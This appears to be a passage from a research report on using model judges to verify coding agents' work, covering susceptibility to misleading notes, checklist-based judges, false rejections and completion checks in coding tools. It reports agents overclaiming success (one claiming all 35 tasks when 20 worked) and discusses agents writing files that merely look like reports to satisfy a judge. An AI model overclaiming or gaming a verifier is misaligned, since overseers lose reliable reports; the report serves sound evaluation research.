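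Deferring to an expert sometimes helps. A contrary note corrected 30% of the verdicts Sonnet had originally got wrong, but it also reversed 18% of the right ones. An instruction not to trust earlier reviews cut these rates to 12% and 5%. If Sonnet were right on 80 of 100 runs and every run came with a contrary note, the notes would reverse about 14 right verdicts and correct 6 wrong ones. With the instruction, they would reverse 4 and correct about 2. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would face, so it might work less well against other influences.

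Even a casual remark from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the run changed about one correct verdict in ten. A note inserted into the agent's own transcript still had roughly half the effect of one in the judge's instructions. An agent's confident closing message might therefore influence a judge similarly, although Brown and colleagues didn't test that directly.

### Which kind of independence helps?

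In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) got much better results from a judge that runs no code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first explored the project and wrote a checklist for the requested fix. GPT-5 then graded each proposed patch against the checklist. It received the problem description, the checklist and the final patch, but no record of what the agent had said or done along the way. The researchers left out that record because earlier work had found that an agent's reasoning can sway the judge.

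The checklist judge's scores predicted hidden test results with an AUROC of 0.89. When it chose the best of 16 patches by a Qwen coding model, 54.2% of the chosen patches passed, compared with 39.6% for a random choice and 50.2% for a judge without a checklist. Always choosing a passing patch when one existed would have raised the share to 65.6%. Most of the gain over random choice came from having a judge at all, and the checklist added four points.

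| Judge | What it could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouzenia and colleagues | Recorded commands and output, without the agent's reasoning | 31 of 34 accepted results were right |
| Advani | The conversation, including tool results | AUROC of 0.64 at best |
| Brown and colleagues | The full record, tools to inspect the work, and a misleading note | Up to 40% of correct verdicts overturned |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | The problem, the patch and a checklist based on the project | AUROC of 0.89 |

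The two favourable results come from judges that didn't see the agent's reasoning or its account of the work. The judges that did poorly also saw somebody's confident opinion about the outcome. RUIBench fits this pattern, since a fresh copy of Codex's model could recognise most of Codex's false claims from the final images.

Differences in the work being judged may explain part of the contrast. The wrong runs in Advani's test had all ended with a confident claim, while many of the failed patches in the other study were probably easier to spot. The AnalysisAgent result is also weak evidence about how well its judge filters, since precision was almost the same without the judge.

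Using a different model as the judge has the weakest support. It didn't help AnalysisAgent, and most of Advani's judges came from different families than the agents they judged. But models can favour their own answers, which is a reason not to let one judge its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models in which the more capable ones were no less biased in this way.

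A model's bias toward its own work probably matters most where quality is subjective, as in graphic design. The model has less room to favour its own work on a narrower question, such as whether Infer left a report about Checkstyle.

Independent evidence is more useful the more directly it settles the question. In BOBA-Bench, a message saying only that verification had failed raised chain completion by eight points because it was based on hidden tests. The judges in the confirmation-bias study also had independent evidence, but they could overrule it. A framework can avoid that problem by treating test results as final and using the model to judge only the requirements that no test covers.

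Clear criteria also help. In *LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026), three model judges scored 92 attempts to turn a design into a working web page. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.46 with criteria written by a model and 0.60 with criteria written by experienced engineers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges can agree and still be wrong, but anyone can at least check a criterion such as "created the token file before the components" against the record.

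### What a second judge costs

The direct cost of a judge can be small. Removing AnalysisAgent's judge saved three cents per task but raised the cost of each verified success from 38 cents to about 45, because the agent succeeded less often without it.

False rejections are a larger concern. Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored low on the checklist. Of the criteria those patches failed, 54% pointed to something substantive, such as a missed edge case. The other 46% were of little use, often because they required one particular fix. GPT-5 both graded the patches and classified the failed criteria, so it may have classified too many of its own objections as substantive. Brown and colleagues found that on four of their five sets of tasks, a misleading note turned a judge against correct work more easily than in favour of faulty work.

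A false rejection before submission can start a repair loop. The agent may change something that already worked, or continue until its budget runs out. In 23% of AnalysisAgent's failed runs, the judge had rejected the work at least five times. Some of those rejections were surely correct, and the agent couldn't do the task. Across all four frameworks, failed runs took 2.8 times as many cycles as successful ones and cost 27% more.

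The agent may also learn to satisfy the judge instead of finishing the task. If a judge rejects the help page because it found no report on Checkstyle's files, the agent could run the analysis, or it could write a file that looks like a report. A more precise explanation of what is missing makes both easier. Training strengthens whichever behavior earns approval, which is why SWE-Universe needed a detector for scripts that only searched the source text. AnalysisAgent's judge was never used with an agent that had trained against it, so its results don't show how reliable it would be with one.

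### Completion checks in current coding tools

In Claude Code, the `/goal` command turns on the evaluator described earlier, which reads the conversation after each turn. Anthropic says a fresh model, rather than the one doing the work, decides whether the goal has been met.

The second judge is usually a different model from the agent, but it has only the agent's own account to go on. Advani's judges did badly in a similar setting. The main defence is a well-chosen completion condition. Anthropic recommends including a measurable end state, a stated way of proving that the agent has reached it, and any limits on what the agent may change. The condition can also limit the number of turns.

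Claude Code also has some protection against endless loops. The evaluator can mark the condition as impossible, which ends the goal and records it as failed. If the agent goes several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user. It also delays the evaluation while background commands are running, so an unfinished test run doesn't count as a result.

A Stop hook can run a script each time the agent finishes a turn, and that script can supply evidence that doesn't depend on the conversation. A script that opens Infer's report and searches for Checkstyle's files is a much stronger check than a model reading about them.

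Other tools leave more of this to the developer. OpenAI lets users attach their own evaluators to its coding agent, according to VentureBeat. Developers using LangGraph or Google's Agent Development Kit, two toolkits for building agents, have to define the critic and the stopping rule themselves.

Gupta and Chandwani used hooks in Claude Code and Google's Gemini command-line tool to check web pages while the agents worked. After each preview, a program looked for crashes, blank pages and broken links, and returned a diagnosis with a suggested next step. Codex had no equivalent hook when they ran their tests, so its agent got only the raw output. Across the tools, agents recovered from 70.3% of the observed errors. It is unclear how many they would have fixed without the diagnosis, but a program can reliably report a fault like a blank page, and an agent has little reason to dispute it.

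### What to report about an agent's success

Reports of an agent's success should give both the commit rate and the verified success rate, ideally with the number of tasks behind each. The commit rate alone hides false acceptances, and users can't judge how far to trust a submitted result from the verified rate alone. Both rates should come from the same runs. Otherwise, a lucky run can make the agent seem to claim less success than it achieves, as may have happened with ExecutionAgent and GPT-5-nano.

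The report should also state who wrote the verifier and what it tests. If the agent wrote it, or the framework used it to decide when to stop, the "verified" rate may be little more than a second commit rate. Even an outside verifier can measure the wrong thing, as when the same RepoLaunch container counts as a complete build in one study and a failure in another. If a model gave the verdicts, readers need to know which model, what information it was given, and how often its verdicts matched human verdicts on a checked sample.

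In each of three runs, mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have completed all 35 tasks. Researchers checked one run against reference setups they had built by hand and found that 20 of the 35 results worked. One person did most of the checking, and the same team had designed a competing framework.
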